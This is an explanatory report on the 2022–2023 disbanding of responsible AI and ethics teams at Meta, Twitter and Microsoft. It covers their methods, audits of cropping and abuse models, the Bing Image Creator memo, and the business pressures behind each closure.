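# The 2022–2023 disbanding of responsible AI teams at Meta, Twitter and Microsoft

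## Why technology companies hired ethics teams, and how Meta dissolved its own

Between September 2022 and March 2023, Meta, Twitter and Microsoft each closed a team whose job was to find and reduce the social harms of the company's products. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and was itself called Facebook until October 2021. The industry calls most of this work responsible AI, which covers the fairness, safety, transparency and social effects of AI systems. Meta's team had a wider brief and reviewed new products whether or not they used AI.

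All three companies were practising embedded ethics, which means placing people responsible for ethical questions inside the company or team that builds a product. These people can raise objections while it is still being designed, whereas outside critics usually see it after launch, when changes are expensive.

Companies can place ethics staff in a central team that serves many product teams, or within a single product team. A product team is the engineers, designers and managers who build and release a particular product. A central team can compare products and face less pressure from any one launch date, but it depends on product teams to consult it. Staff inside a product team hear of plans sooner, but they report to someone who wants the product released.

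Corporate ethics teams mostly grew out of the scandals of 2016 to 2018. Vanham, Meyer and Murray (2022), in *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies*, trace them to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that allegedly misused the data of millions of Facebook users to influence the 2016 US presidential election. They also mention the record $5 billion fine that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, imposed on Facebook in 2019. Facebook had set up its team a year earlier, so the fine can't have been the reason. The Cambridge Analytica scandal may well have been, along with the news that Russian users had spread propaganda on the network (Fortune, 2019).

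In 2022, inflation and weak advertising sales pushed large technology companies to slow hiring and cut costs, People Matters reported, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned staff of a severe downturn. The three closures followed within seven months, though the pressures differed: Meta's revenue was falling, Twitter had changed owners, and Microsoft was racing to release new products.

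### A general practitioner for products

Margaret Gould Stewart, Facebook's vice president of product design, founded the company's central Responsible Innovation team in 2018. The team still had only about two dozen members when it closed, according to Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*. In 2020 Facebook hired Zvika Krieger, formerly head of technology policy at the World Economic Forum, to run it day to day. *Scoop*, Axios' report on the hire, said that Krieger and the team answered to Stewart. This placed the ethics staff in product design rather than legal or compliance. Their backgrounds ranged from anthropology and neuroscience to civil rights and law.

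Facebook already had much larger teams for particular problems such as privacy, safety and misuse. To explain why it added a small central team for everything, Stewart (2021), in *Breadth & depth*, compared that team to a general practitioner. It saw "the whole patient", tried to catch problems early, and referred the product team to the right specialist when necessary.

For the examination, Stewart's team used a list of ten "dimensions": safety, privacy and data protection, well-being, autonomy, economic security, voice, fairness and inclusion, constructive discourse, civic engagement, and environmental sustainability. The team took inspiration for these from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, then consulted ethicists and experts on civil and human rights. The list gave product teams a shared vocabulary for what a product might damage and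 for conflicts between dimensions. Early in the pandemic, for example, WhatsApp limited how many times a user could forward a message at once. The limit improved safety by slowing misinformation, but it restricted voice by also slowing useful health advice, and no design would have fully satisfied both.

Part of the work was teaching. Every new employee got a short introduction to responsible innovation in the first days of orientation, and the company's technical boot camps included a core course on it (Stewart, 2021, *Problems versus dilemmas*).

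### One product through the process

The same essay gives the example of Instagram's Equity team, which wanted to help Black-owned businesses in the United States find customers. The team built a "Black-owned" label that a business with an Instagram shop could choose to show on its profile and product pages. The label also made these businesses easier for harassers to find.

The product team, working fast, went to the Responsible Innovation team for help. Teams could drop in during office hours or ask for something more formal, such as a Foresight Workshop, a session for thinking through what might go wrong with a product that did not exist yet. Stewart doesn't say which this team did. The central team's workshops and round tables could include a filmmaker, a philosopher or an artist alongside academic experts and members of communities the product might affect.

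The next step was usually to pick the dimensions that mattered. For the label, Stewart describes a conflict between people's safety and their agency and economic security. The central team would then bring in specialists in those subjects. It could also put the idea to the Inclusive Product Council, a group of employees who commented on new products from their own experience. The work on the Instagram label included in-depth research with Black-owned businesses and consultation with outside experts on what such businesses need.

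The decision then returned to the product team, which "took proactive steps", in Stewart's words, to support the businesses and reduce hurtful interactions, and the label launched. Stewart doesn't list those steps, though they are the only part a shop owner would notice.

### Advice without a veto

Nothing in Stewart's essays or Krieger's public remarks suggests that the team could have stopped the label. Stewart wrote that other teams, such as those for privacy and safety, reviewed products before launch, while her own team gave "early and broad support". Reviewers of that kind had the power to hold a product back. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, for the US broadcaster NPR, that until 2025 Meta could not release a product update to users without approval from its risk assessors.

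Krieger defended this approach at a panel that Axios' *Facebook's new plan to nip product misuse in the bud* covered. He said his main aim was to reach product teams early enough to ask whether they should build the product at all, and that an ethics check a week before launch was "not a real engagement". He also didn't want colleagues to see his team as a roadblock, and said that thinking about harm early often saved time later. This makes sense for a team that depends on invitations, since product teams are unlikely to invite one they see as a roadblock. But a product team that disagreed with the advice, or never asked for it, could carry on.

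The usual example of the team's influence is Facebook Dating, the company's matchmaking service. The team advised against a filter that would let users sort potential matches by race, and the service did not include one. PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'* and Neowin's *Facebook dismantles its 'Responsible Innovation' team, but will remain 'safe and ethical'* both repeat this account from the Wall Street Journal, so they are not independent confirmation. The account also doesn't establish whether the Dating team would have dropped the idea anyway. Still, this seems like a case where advice should work, since the objection can be explained in one sentence.

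In 2019 Meta executives proposed banning Instagram beauty filters that imitate plastic surgery, out of concern for young users' mental health. The Hill's *Zuckerberg 'vetoed,' 'ignored' plans to boost teen well-being on Meta platforms* summarised a lawsuit alleging that Zuckerberg vetoed the proposal by email in April 2020 and told staff to relax or lift a temporary ban already in place. A Meta spokesperson disputed the allegation. Hermiston Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg may be hiding a dirty secret* reported, from the complaint filed by Massachusetts, that Stewart was the executive who pressed for the ban. She replied that she would support the decision, but "I don't think it's the right call given the risks".

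Zuckerberg has since given his side. In his account at a trial in 2026, which Fortune (2026) covered, removing the filters altogether would have been too "paternalistic", and Meta settled on allowing them while neither making nor recommending any itself. So the proposal had some effect. None of these reports says that the Responsible Innovation team drafted it, and it would be wrong to count the episode as the team's defeat. But Stewart was a vice president with a direct line to the chief executive, and she could only put her objection on record. Her two dozen staff can hardly have had more power than she did. (Researchers have found ethics staff elsewhere with similarly little authority.)

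### The closure

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded the team. According to Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*, Krieger had left earlier that year. Meta expected to move most members to other roles in the company but did not guarantee anyone a job.

Meta spokesman Eric Porterfield said the company remained committed to the team's goals. Meta said it disbanded the team because issue-specific teams would make better use of the resources it spent on safe and ethical design, IT World Canada reported. This explanation was so thin that Engadget wrote that Meta had given no reason. Six months later, Microsoft defended closing its own team in similar terms, saying the work belonged closer to the products.

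Meta's reason deserves to be taken seriously, because its specialist teams had the staff numbers and legal backing that Responsible Innovation lacked. Meta says more than 3,000 people work primarily on privacy, and its chief privacy officer, Michel Protti, dates the build-up to the summer of 2019. An agreement with the FTC dating from 2012 also required the company to review products for privacy. A reviewer who can withhold approval is better able to stop a harmful launch than someone who can only advise.

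Stewart had answered this argument fifteen months before Meta made it. She wrote in *Breadth & depth* that privacy, safety and well-being are "often overlapping and in tension with each other", and a specialist looks at only one of them. A privacy team could approve the Instagram label because the businesses choose to show it, while a safety team could object to it. Neither team would be responsible for weighing the extra sales against the extra harassment, or for asking whether Instagram should build the label at all. Meta may have expected its specialists to talk to one another, but the reports of the closure include no statement from the company about who would now consider these concerns together.

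In July 2022 Meta reported its first fall in revenue since going public a decade earlier, and Zuckerberg said that teams were "going to shrink". By September its shares had lost more than half their January value. Taylor attributed the slide to a general sell-off in technology stocks, disappointing earnings and doubts about the $10 billion Meta was investing in the metaverse, its project for shared virtual worlds. In November the company laid off 11,000 people, 13% of its workforce, according to VentureBeat.

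The staffing figures alone don't support the conclusion that Meta closed the team to save money. If 11,000 people were 13% of the workforce, Meta employed about 85,000, and the team's two dozen members were roughly 0.03% of that total. Most of them were also due to stay on the payroll.

Krieger's explanation is more convincing. "Once the belt gets tightened," he told Vanham and colleagues, teams like his face "a higher bar" for showing how much impact they have. He pointed out that Meta still had thousands of employees working on privacy, hate speech and misinformation, because people avoid a platform full of toxic speech. A finance department can see how those teams protect the business. Krieger's team had much less to show, because its best-known success was preventing a filter from being made. On this account, the fall in revenue mattered mainly because it led managers to ask every team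 for proof of its value, and a team that prevents harm can offer very little.

Hemant Taneja, a venture capitalist who chairs the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs, told the same reporters that companies like Meta had got their governance and business model wrong early on, so their ethics work was always "reactive". Taneja was also promoting start-ups from his own portfolio as the better alternative, but his description does fit Meta's team, which was founded in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

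### What Meta did next

Meta had a second, similarly named group, the Responsible AI team. Formed in 2019, it looked for problems in the company's AI systems, such as training data that was not diverse enough, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. Meta merged it into a Social Impact team in the summer of 2022. The Responsible AI team was still publishing in January 2023, when Meta (2023) described a year's work that included preventing bias in ad delivery.

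In November 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that Meta was breaking up this team as well. A spokesperson confirmed, according to Verdict, that most members went to the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February to build products, and the rest to AI infrastructure. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* quoted another statement, from the spokesman Jon Carvill, that the staff would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts" on responsible AI. Meta moved these staff rather than dismissing them, and working in product groups may bring them closer to the decisions, but their managers are now responsible for shipping the product.

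In May 2025 Allyn and Bond reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, which would reduce the role of the specialist reviewers on whom its 2022 argument depended. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team then verifies for itself that it has met the requirements. A person can still review a project, for instance when it raises new risks, but this no longer happens by default, and the product team decides whether to ask for a review.

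Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. According to the documents, however, the company was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Whether nine in ten changes to Meta's products are low-risk depends on who classifies them, and that process now begins with a form that the product team completes. Krieger, who had left the company three years earlier, raised this objection with NPR. He said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not primarily evaluate them on privacy. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

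Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, also made a reasonable case for automation. She told NPR that software could cut duplicated effort, as long as people kept a check on it. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) rejected even automation with human checks, arguing that AI is not suited to the task.

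In October 2025, Meta dismissed more than 100 people from its risk organisation, most of whom had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Protti told staff that the company was replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent and automated process.

By March 2026 the new arrangement was official policy. Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year, Protti (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, and experts used to spend hours on intake forms before a review could start. Now AI does the first pass in most cases, while people check its accuracy and concentrate on the newest and most serious problems. Manual processes are to become "the fallback — not the default". The system also scans proposals during development and suggests fixes before testing begins,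 which on paper is the early engagement that Stewart and Krieger wanted. But the checks Protti describes are against "a global library of policies and regulations". He leaves the separate question of whether to build a legal product at all to human judgement, without saying whose.

Meta has meanwhile put new effort into a narrower set of dangers. Its 2025 Frontier AI Framework covers catastrophic misuse of its most advanced models in cyberattacks and in chemical and biological weapons. According to Meta's *Human rights report* (2026), staff model how an attacker might use the system, test it, apply safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and then decide whether to release it. The Responsible Innovation team's process never ended in a release decision. In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a stricter version of the framework and a safety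 report on the company's Muse Spark model. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that in June, a month after Meta began laying off 8,000 employees, it was hiring three of the founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that makes security tools for AI.

Meta's human rights report still covers wider social questions. It addresses eight areas of risk, from free expression to health, that the company identified in a 2022 assessment, and several of them overlap with Stewart's ten dimensions. Meta uses the list to set priorities and report on them once a year, which is quite different from working with an Instagram designer on a sketch of a label.

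## How Twitter's machine learning ethics team was cut after Elon Musk's takeover

Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, known as META but unrelated to the company Meta, mostly tested systems that were already running and then published the results, whereas Meta's Responsible Innovation team tried to get involved before products were built. The Twitter team's main tool was the algorithmic audit, a systematic test of whether an automated system treats groups of people differently or causes other harm.

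Twitter formed its META team in 2021, according to Gizmodo (2022). Rumman Chowdhury, who had led responsible AI work at the consultancy Accenture, became its director early that year. She had founded Parity AI, a start-up for auditing AI models, two months before Twitter hired her and her staff, according to Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021). The team had 18 members when it closed, according to a March 2023 report that Prasashan carried.

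In April 2021 Twitter put the team in charge of a company-wide programme called Responsible ML (machine learning). The company promised to study possible harms from its own algorithms and publish analyses over the following months. It said the findings might lead it to change the product, or even remove an algorithm, and that it would also share some of its unsuccessful attempts.

The team was part of Cortex, Twitter's central machine learning organisation, according to the company's job advertisement *META AI Risk and Security Lead*. Chowdhury was building an audit process there. The people responsible for a model would answer questions used to classify it as high, medium or low risk, and her staff would then test it with them. She wanted the team to be "trusted consultants", which suggests that, like Meta's team, it had no veto. But it could publish its results, and managers find public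 results harder to ignore than private advice.

### Who stays in the picture

In autumn 2020 users complained that Twitter's automatic photo previews favoured light-skinned over dark-skinned people and sometimes showed a woman's body instead of her head. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra tested both complaints in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021).

The previews relied on a model that predicted saliency, meaning how strongly each part of an image draws people's gaze. The model scored every point on a grid over the photograph. A cropping program then trimmed either the width or the height to fit the required shape, keeping the highest-scoring point inside the preview. If the scores on the left and right were almost symmetrical, the program cropped to the centre.

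For the test, the researchers collected labelled photographs of celebrities and compared Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They drew one photograph at random from each of two groups, joined them side by side and recorded which person had the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times for each of the six pairs of groups.

Their standard was demographic parity, under which each group should win about half the time. If p(a) and p(b) are the shares of contests that groups a and b win, the model has a disparate impact on group a when p(a)/p(b) ≤ 1 − ε, where ε is the deviation from parity the auditor allows. White women won 63.5% of their contests with Black men, so the ratio for Black men was 0.365/0.635, or about 0.57, compared with 1 at parity. Overall, the model strongly favoured women over men and, less strongly, white people over Black people.

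The racial gap depended on how the photographs were compared. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately and then compared the highest scores, the model favoured Black men over white men, and the gap between white and Black women shrank. The preference for women remained. One possible explanation for the racial gap is that most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. The researchers called this speculative and added that no such explanation would excuse the disparity.

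They found little support for the complaint about women's bodies. In 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, the crop missed the head in at most three of each, usually because of something like the number on a sports jersey. The sample was small, but the pattern was the same for both sexes.

The paper's most general finding is that always picking the highest-scoring point can turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in who appears. If two people in a photograph score 0.51 and 0.49, the program keeps the first person in the preview every time, whereas picking at random in proportion to the scores would show them almost equally often. Everyone who uploads the same picture also gets the same crop, and popular accounts then spread it further. The paper named this effect "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for the input that gives the highest value, but left measuring its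 size to later work.

Random selection would have reduced the disparity, but the researchers recommended replacing saliency-based cropping with something that gave users more control. Even if a model selected each group exactly half the time, the person who posted the photograph would still not be choosing who appeared in it.

Twitter did drop it, and Gizmodo credits the team's research, but the order of events makes that credit less clear. Chowdhury told Tech Brew that senior leaders had committed in October 2020, before she arrived, to fixing the problem. The company then introduced a prototype that showed standard-shaped photographs in full and cropped others to the centre, and her team investigated after that. The audit seems to have justified and explained a change that was already under way.

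Twitter's META team also published its code so that outsiders could repeat the analysis. In the summer of 2021 it held a "bias bounty", a competition modelled on the rewards that companies pay hackers for reporting security flaws. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* described the results, which Chowdhury presented at the hacker conference DEF CON. The winning entry showed that the cropping model was biased towards faces that were slim, young, light or warm in skin tone and stereotypically feminine. Other prize-winners found biases against white or grey hair and in favour of English over Arabic script. The best argument for the bounty is probably that the team's own test had compared people only by race and gender, so it could not have revealed a bias about age, weight or language.

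### Harmless tweets marked as abusive

The team later audited a system, invisible to users, that limited the reach of what Twitter called marginal abuse. Twitter removed tweets that broke its rules, but left up marginal abuse, such as insults that fell just short of a violation. A model scored each English tweet from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be marginally abusive. If the score passed a threshold, Twitter stopped recommending the tweet to people who did not follow its author. Twitter also used the scores to help rank replies. People whose harmless tweets scored too high would lose readers without knowing why.

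In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) looked for the kinds of tweet that the abuse model wrongly flagged. An auditor would normally need to know each author's race, religion or sexuality, which Twitter had good reason not to collect, so the researchers started from the model's errors instead. Five people had judged each tweet in the sample, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. They then trained a simple second model to predict, from a tweet's words alone, whether the abuse model had wrongly flagged it. The second model gave a weight to each of the 6,313 words in its vocabulary, and the researchers read through the top 350.

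Many were words for groups of people, such as "gay", "muslim" and "black". Others were slurs that the groups they target have reclaimed, or words like "racist" that people use when they object to abuse. Political words from both the right ("conservative" and "republican") and the left ("liberal" and "socialist") also appeared.

A likely cause was the way Twitter had gathered its training examples. Abuse is rare, so the company sampled tweets that the existing model already scored highly or that users were likely to report. A word like "queer" therefore appeared in abusive tweets more often in the training data than on Twitter, and the next version of the model could learn to treat the word as a sign of abuse.

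To fix the problem, the researchers added about 46,000 ordinary tweets containing the affected words, which enlarged the training set by 9%. They then checked the retrained model on 33 keywords. They left political and sexual terms for later.

The gains were modest. One measure was the chance that the model scored an abusive tweet without the keyword above a harmless tweet containing it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The gap between the best and worst keywords on this measure narrowed from 0.317 to 0.264. Some keywords improved and others got worse, and Yee and colleagues could not explain why. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 0.963 to 0.961 on a similar scale. Yee and colleagues also warned that the human verdicts might be biased, so a model could match them perfectly and still be unfair.

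The technology magazine Wired reported that Twitter put the retrained model into use in mid-2022. That seems sensible because the model lost so little accuracy, though the change can't have made much difference to most of the people affected.

According to Platformer, the company had published a more awkward result in October 2021, which showed that its algorithm amplified tweets from right-wing politicians more than those from the left in six of the seven countries studied, all but Germany. The researchers could not say whether the cause was the algorithm itself or how politicians and their followers used Twitter.

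### From the takeover to the last resignation

Platformer had praised this openness in November 2021, but added that "teams like this are fragile" and that budget cuts or a reorganisation could end them. Chowdhury's reasons for joining pointed to the same weakness. She had looked for a company where her team would have access to senior leaders, and she told Tech Brew that leaders who cared about the work would find the money for it.

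Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. Wired reported that members of the team had hurried to post their papers publicly before that date. *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs as critics see a 'lack of care'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022) reported that on his first day as owner Musk removed the board and fired the top executives, including the chief executive, Parag Agrawal. The people he removed included the leaders who had supported the team.

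A week later, on the evening of Thursday 3 November, Twitter emailed all staff to say that layoffs would follow and that they should stay at home on Friday. Chowdhury posted a screenshot that appeared to show her locked out of her work email. By Friday, Kristian Lum, a researcher, had written that Twitter had laid off everyone on the team except one person. That person, Luca Belli, resigned later that month.

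Twitter laid off about half of its 7,500 employees. Its machine learning ethics team, known as META, lost 17 of its 18 members. None of the reports mentions an offer of other work, whereas Meta had moved most of its own team to new roles. Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of safety and integrity, said front-line moderators were the least affected group. The company eliminated its human rights team and an engineering team that made the service usable for people with disabilities.

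### Money or ideology

Musk defended the layoffs as a whole by writing that he had no choice "when the company is losing over $4M/day", but he gave no details of the losses. If each of the 18 members of Twitter's META team cost the company an assumed $500,000 a year, the whole team cost $9 million a year, or a little over two days of losses at Musk's figure. This doesn't refute Musk, since a company cutting half its staff will get there partly by closing many small teams, but the losses alone can't explain why this team lost nearly everyone.

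Chowdhury believes that the new leadership mistook ethics work for ideology. In *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter's Culture From the Inside* (Chowdhury, 2023), she wrote of the harms that come from "unchecked power in tech". But she has also given a more ordinary explanation for the cuts to such teams across the industry, one quite close to Musk's own reason. In the report carried by Prasashan, she said that companies see AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center" and that many were thinking only of the short term.

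Either hostility to progressive causes or a decision to keep only what the service needed to run from day to day could explain why Twitter closed its human rights and ethics teams. The second explanation better fits the loss of the accessibility engineers. Ordinary cost-cutting can also eliminate a whole research group. VentureBeat reported that Meta's layoffs that same month included Probability, a 50-person team that worked on machine learning infrastructure.

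Better evidence would come from inside Twitter. Cortex's other research groups also brought in no revenue, but they did not work on ethics. If they lost nearly everyone too, saving money would be the more likely reason for the cuts, but if they kept half their people, Chowdhury's account would look much stronger. Messages between the managers who drew up the lists could show which explanation is right, particularly if they discussed the team's cost or their opinion of its politics. It would also help to know whether Twitter hired auditors once its finances had improved.

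The team's published work gives only limited support to the charge that it was ideological. Its abuse audit reported that the model penalised both conservative and left-wing vocabulary, though a critic could point out that the researchers then corrected the errors for identity terms and postponed correcting the political ones.

### What remained, and X since then

Much of the team's work survived because it was published. Anyone can still use the cropping code to run the test on new photographs, and another company could use the keyword method on its own abuse filter. Others can also copy the format of the bias bounty.

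Twitter lost the people who could test its live systems with its own data. Joan Deitchman, an engineering manager on the team, said the work that ended included studies of algorithmic amplification and efforts to give users more choice over algorithms. The abuse audit was also unfinished, since it covered only English and hadn't examined whether the human verdicts were reliable. Outsiders can't take over that work without the model's scores. Amnesty International USA (2022) said it was "incredibly concerned" about the loss of the ethics and human rights teams, and that Twitter had consistently failed to deal with abuse.

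On 31 March 2023 Twitter published much of the code for its recommendation algorithm, which was more than the team had ever released about how the feed worked. The company held back the trained models and the data, so readers could see which signals the system used but couldn't measure how it treated different groups. Meanwhile, researchers were losing access to data that had been mostly free for more than a decade, and Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023) put the new price at $210,000 a month.

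Gizmodo asked Twitter in November 2022 whether its AI accountability work would continue and received no immediate answer. Musk renamed the service X in July 2023, and the company does not appear to have announced a comparable audit team since.

In January 2026 regulators in several countries, including Ofcom in the United Kingdom, opened investigations into Grok, the chatbot built into X, after people used it to produce sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. Nobody has shown that the 2022 cut contributed to the problem. Musk's AI company xAI built Grok after Twitter's META team was gone, and the team's published audits covered cropping, ranking and abuse detection, not image generation. If the team had survived, it might have tested the tool and warned about it, but its members acted as consultants and probably could not have stopped the release.

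## How Microsoft closed its ethics and society team while adopting OpenAI's models

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last seven members of its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles. At the time it was adding models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, across its products. Nearly all of what is known from inside the company comes from Schiffer and Newton's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023), a report in the technology newsletter Platformer. It draws on unnamed current and former employees, a recording of a meeting and an internal memo. Microsoft has confirmed the closure and the number of jobs cut. Meyer's *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023) also quotes the recording, but takes the quotes from Platformer.

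### Writing the rules and applying them

The Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft set up in 2019, writes the company's AI rules. Its rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, requires product teams to begin by assessing the harm an AI system could do, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). The office also reviews what it calls sensitive uses. These are systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

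A former employee told Platformer that colleagues would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The ethics and society team showed them how to apply the principles and wrote rules where none existed. For instance, fairness is one of Microsoft's six AI principles, but a designer can't tell from that word alone whether an image generator should accept prompts that name a living painter.

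In Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, the team's leader described a staff of user researchers, designers, engineers, psychologists and ethicists. The team built tools that product teams could use on their own, including Judgment Call, a card game in which players write imaginary reviews of a product. *Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) presents it as a mixture of value sensitive design, which considers human values throughout a product's design, and design fiction, which uses invented stories about technology.

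Everyday Ethics' *Judgment Call The Game* describes how players begin by choosing a real or fictional product and listing its stakeholders, including people it affects indirectly or leaves out. Each player then draws cards that give them a rating, a stakeholder and one of Microsoft's principles, and writes a review as that stakeholder describing how the product has affected them. For example, a player who drew a low rating, an illustrator and fairness might write, as the illustrator, that an image generator had copied her style and taken her customers.

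The group then has a specific complaint to discuss. The team's leader thought a game would help because most people avoid conflict, and it's easier to criticise a colleague's product when writing as an invented customer. But players can write only what they can imagine, and the leader warned that the game could not replace proper user research.

The team published Judgment Call in a toolkit with two other methods, and outsiders can still use all three. In Harms Modeling, a product team lists possible harms and judges how severe, likely and frequent each would be, much as security engineers do with attacks. In Community Jury, people whom a product might affect meet with its makers and a neutral moderator for an hour and a half to three hours.

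### From about 30 people to none

The ethics and society team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, Platformer reported. A reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven. John Montgomery, Microsoft's corporate vice president of AI, then met the team, and Platformer obtained audio of the meeting.

In the recording, Montgomery said that pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models, and the ones that came after them, to customers "at a very high speed". Because of this, Montgomery said, much of the team would move to other parts of the company.

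One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying the team had always worried about Microsoft's negative effects on society and that these were significant. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery replied. He said the pressures were still the same and the staff did not have his view of them.

He also told them the team would survive: "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving." Product teams would do more of the work, and the central group would give up some of its responsibilities. Meta had made a similar argument a month earlier. Microsoft did transfer most of the members. Those who stayed said they were now too few to carry out their plans easily. Research on ethics staff elsewhere has also found reorganisations disruptive.

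On 6 March 2023, about five months after Montgomery assured the team that it would continue, Microsoft called the remaining members to a video meeting with him for a "business critical update" and told them it was eliminating the team. Montgomery may have meant what he said in October, since he was not the one setting the pace, and his description of where the work would go was fairly accurate.

Microsoft's account agrees on the main facts. In *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), Natasha Crampton, who leads the Office of Responsible AI, wrote that the company had moved members of the team into user research and design groups. It had also invested in the staff behind Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. It then closed the rest of the ethics and society team, "which affected seven people". Crampton said experience had shown which structures best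 spread responsible AI practices through the company, and did not mention any pressure to ship.

For the October cut, Montgomery's explanation seems more reliable than Crampton's because he gave it privately to the people affected, soon after the decision. Both explanations could also be true, since a company in a hurry may well prefer ethics specialists who already work with the product team. The reason for the March closure is less certain, because no recording of the March meeting has appeared and cutting seven people saved Microsoft almost nothing.

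### What speed was worth

Microsoft closed the team as part of a company-wide layoff of 10,000 people, about 5% of its workforce. An even 5% cut would have removed less than one job from the seven-person team. If each member cost $500,000 a year, the figure assumed for Twitter's META team, the closure saved Microsoft $3.5 million a year.

Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, Platformer reported. When it relaunched its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day. If the relaunch was going to win one point, delaying it by a day would lose more revenue than the whole team cost in a year.

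The wish to move quickly is therefore a much better explanation than saving on salaries, though nobody has shown that the team ever delayed a launch. Members said they generally tried to support product development, but leaders lost interest in long-term thinking as the company tried to ship AI tools faster than its rivals. The hurry began before the public excitement about chatbots, since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, after the reorganisation.

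Meyer pointed to layoffs as well as the race with competitors. Large technology companies were all cutting jobs at the time, and a role that looked redundant was an obvious target. This explanation fits the March closure quite well, because Microsoft had by then moved most of the team's expertise elsewhere and could argue that it no longer needed the rest.

### The Bing Image Creator memo

In 2022, the ethics and society team tested Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions. The team wrote a memo about the tool's risks, and Platformer quoted from it.

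The testers had found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". This threatened artists' livelihoods, because anyone could get a picture in an artist's style without paying the artist. The team also thought few artists had agreed to let their work train such systems. OpenAI's terms now gave users "full ownership rights" to the images they made, which the team called "ethically suspect" where an image replicated someone's work.

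The memo presented much of this as a danger to Microsoft's brand, through artists' complaints and bad publicity. That was probably sensible, since executives under pressure to ship products have more reason to read a warning about the company's reputation than one about illustrators' incomes.

It made two main proposals. The first was for Microsoft to block prompts that named living artists, which would have been fairly simple, though users might have got round it by describing the style instead. The second, much harder, was to build a marketplace that offered an artist's work for sale whenever someone searched for the artist's name. That would have sent artists some money, but Microsoft would have needed their cooperation and would have had to run a new business.

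Employees said Microsoft adopted neither proposal. The tool launched in a few countries in October 2022, the same month as the reorganisation. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had prompted further work by its responsible AI staff.

Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft could have made other changes. But its reply, as Platformer reported it, did not identify any, so it's impossible to judge whether they helped artists. The reply does confirm that the memo existed and that someone outside the ethics and society team acted on it. The team could evidently get its concerns considered, but it could not insist on the name filter, the easier of its two proposed remedies.

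Platformer wrote that the team had correctly predicted the threat to artists. Its main evidence was a lawsuit that Getty Images, a picture agency, filed in February 2023 against Stability AI, the maker of a competing image generator. Getty alleged that Stability AI had improperly used more than 12 million images for training. The allegation supports the memo's point about consent, but it doesn't establish that artists were losing work. Later in 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over the output of several of its AI products if the customers used the required safeguards, but this did nothing for the artists in the memo.

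### Whether other staff filled the gap

Microsoft's main defence was that its wider investment in responsible AI had grown. A spokesperson told Meyer that over six years the company had put more people dedicated to its AI principles into product teams and had expanded the Office of Responsible AI. Crampton argued that a single team would never have been enough, and that Microsoft had followed its existing approach to privacy, security and accessibility by making staff in every part of the business responsible for the work.

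The early figures support this. In May 2023 Microsoft counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. By the end of the year it had over 400, more than half of them full time, according to its first transparency report. The full-time staff had therefore grown by more than 70, which is about ten times the number of people who lost their jobs in March and more than enough to replace all 30 members of the 2020 team, even if they had all left the company.

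Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that the additional members included existing employees as well as new hires. Some of the team's growth therefore came from giving responsible AI duties to people who already worked at Microsoft. They may be very useful in that work, but they did not add to the company's headcount.

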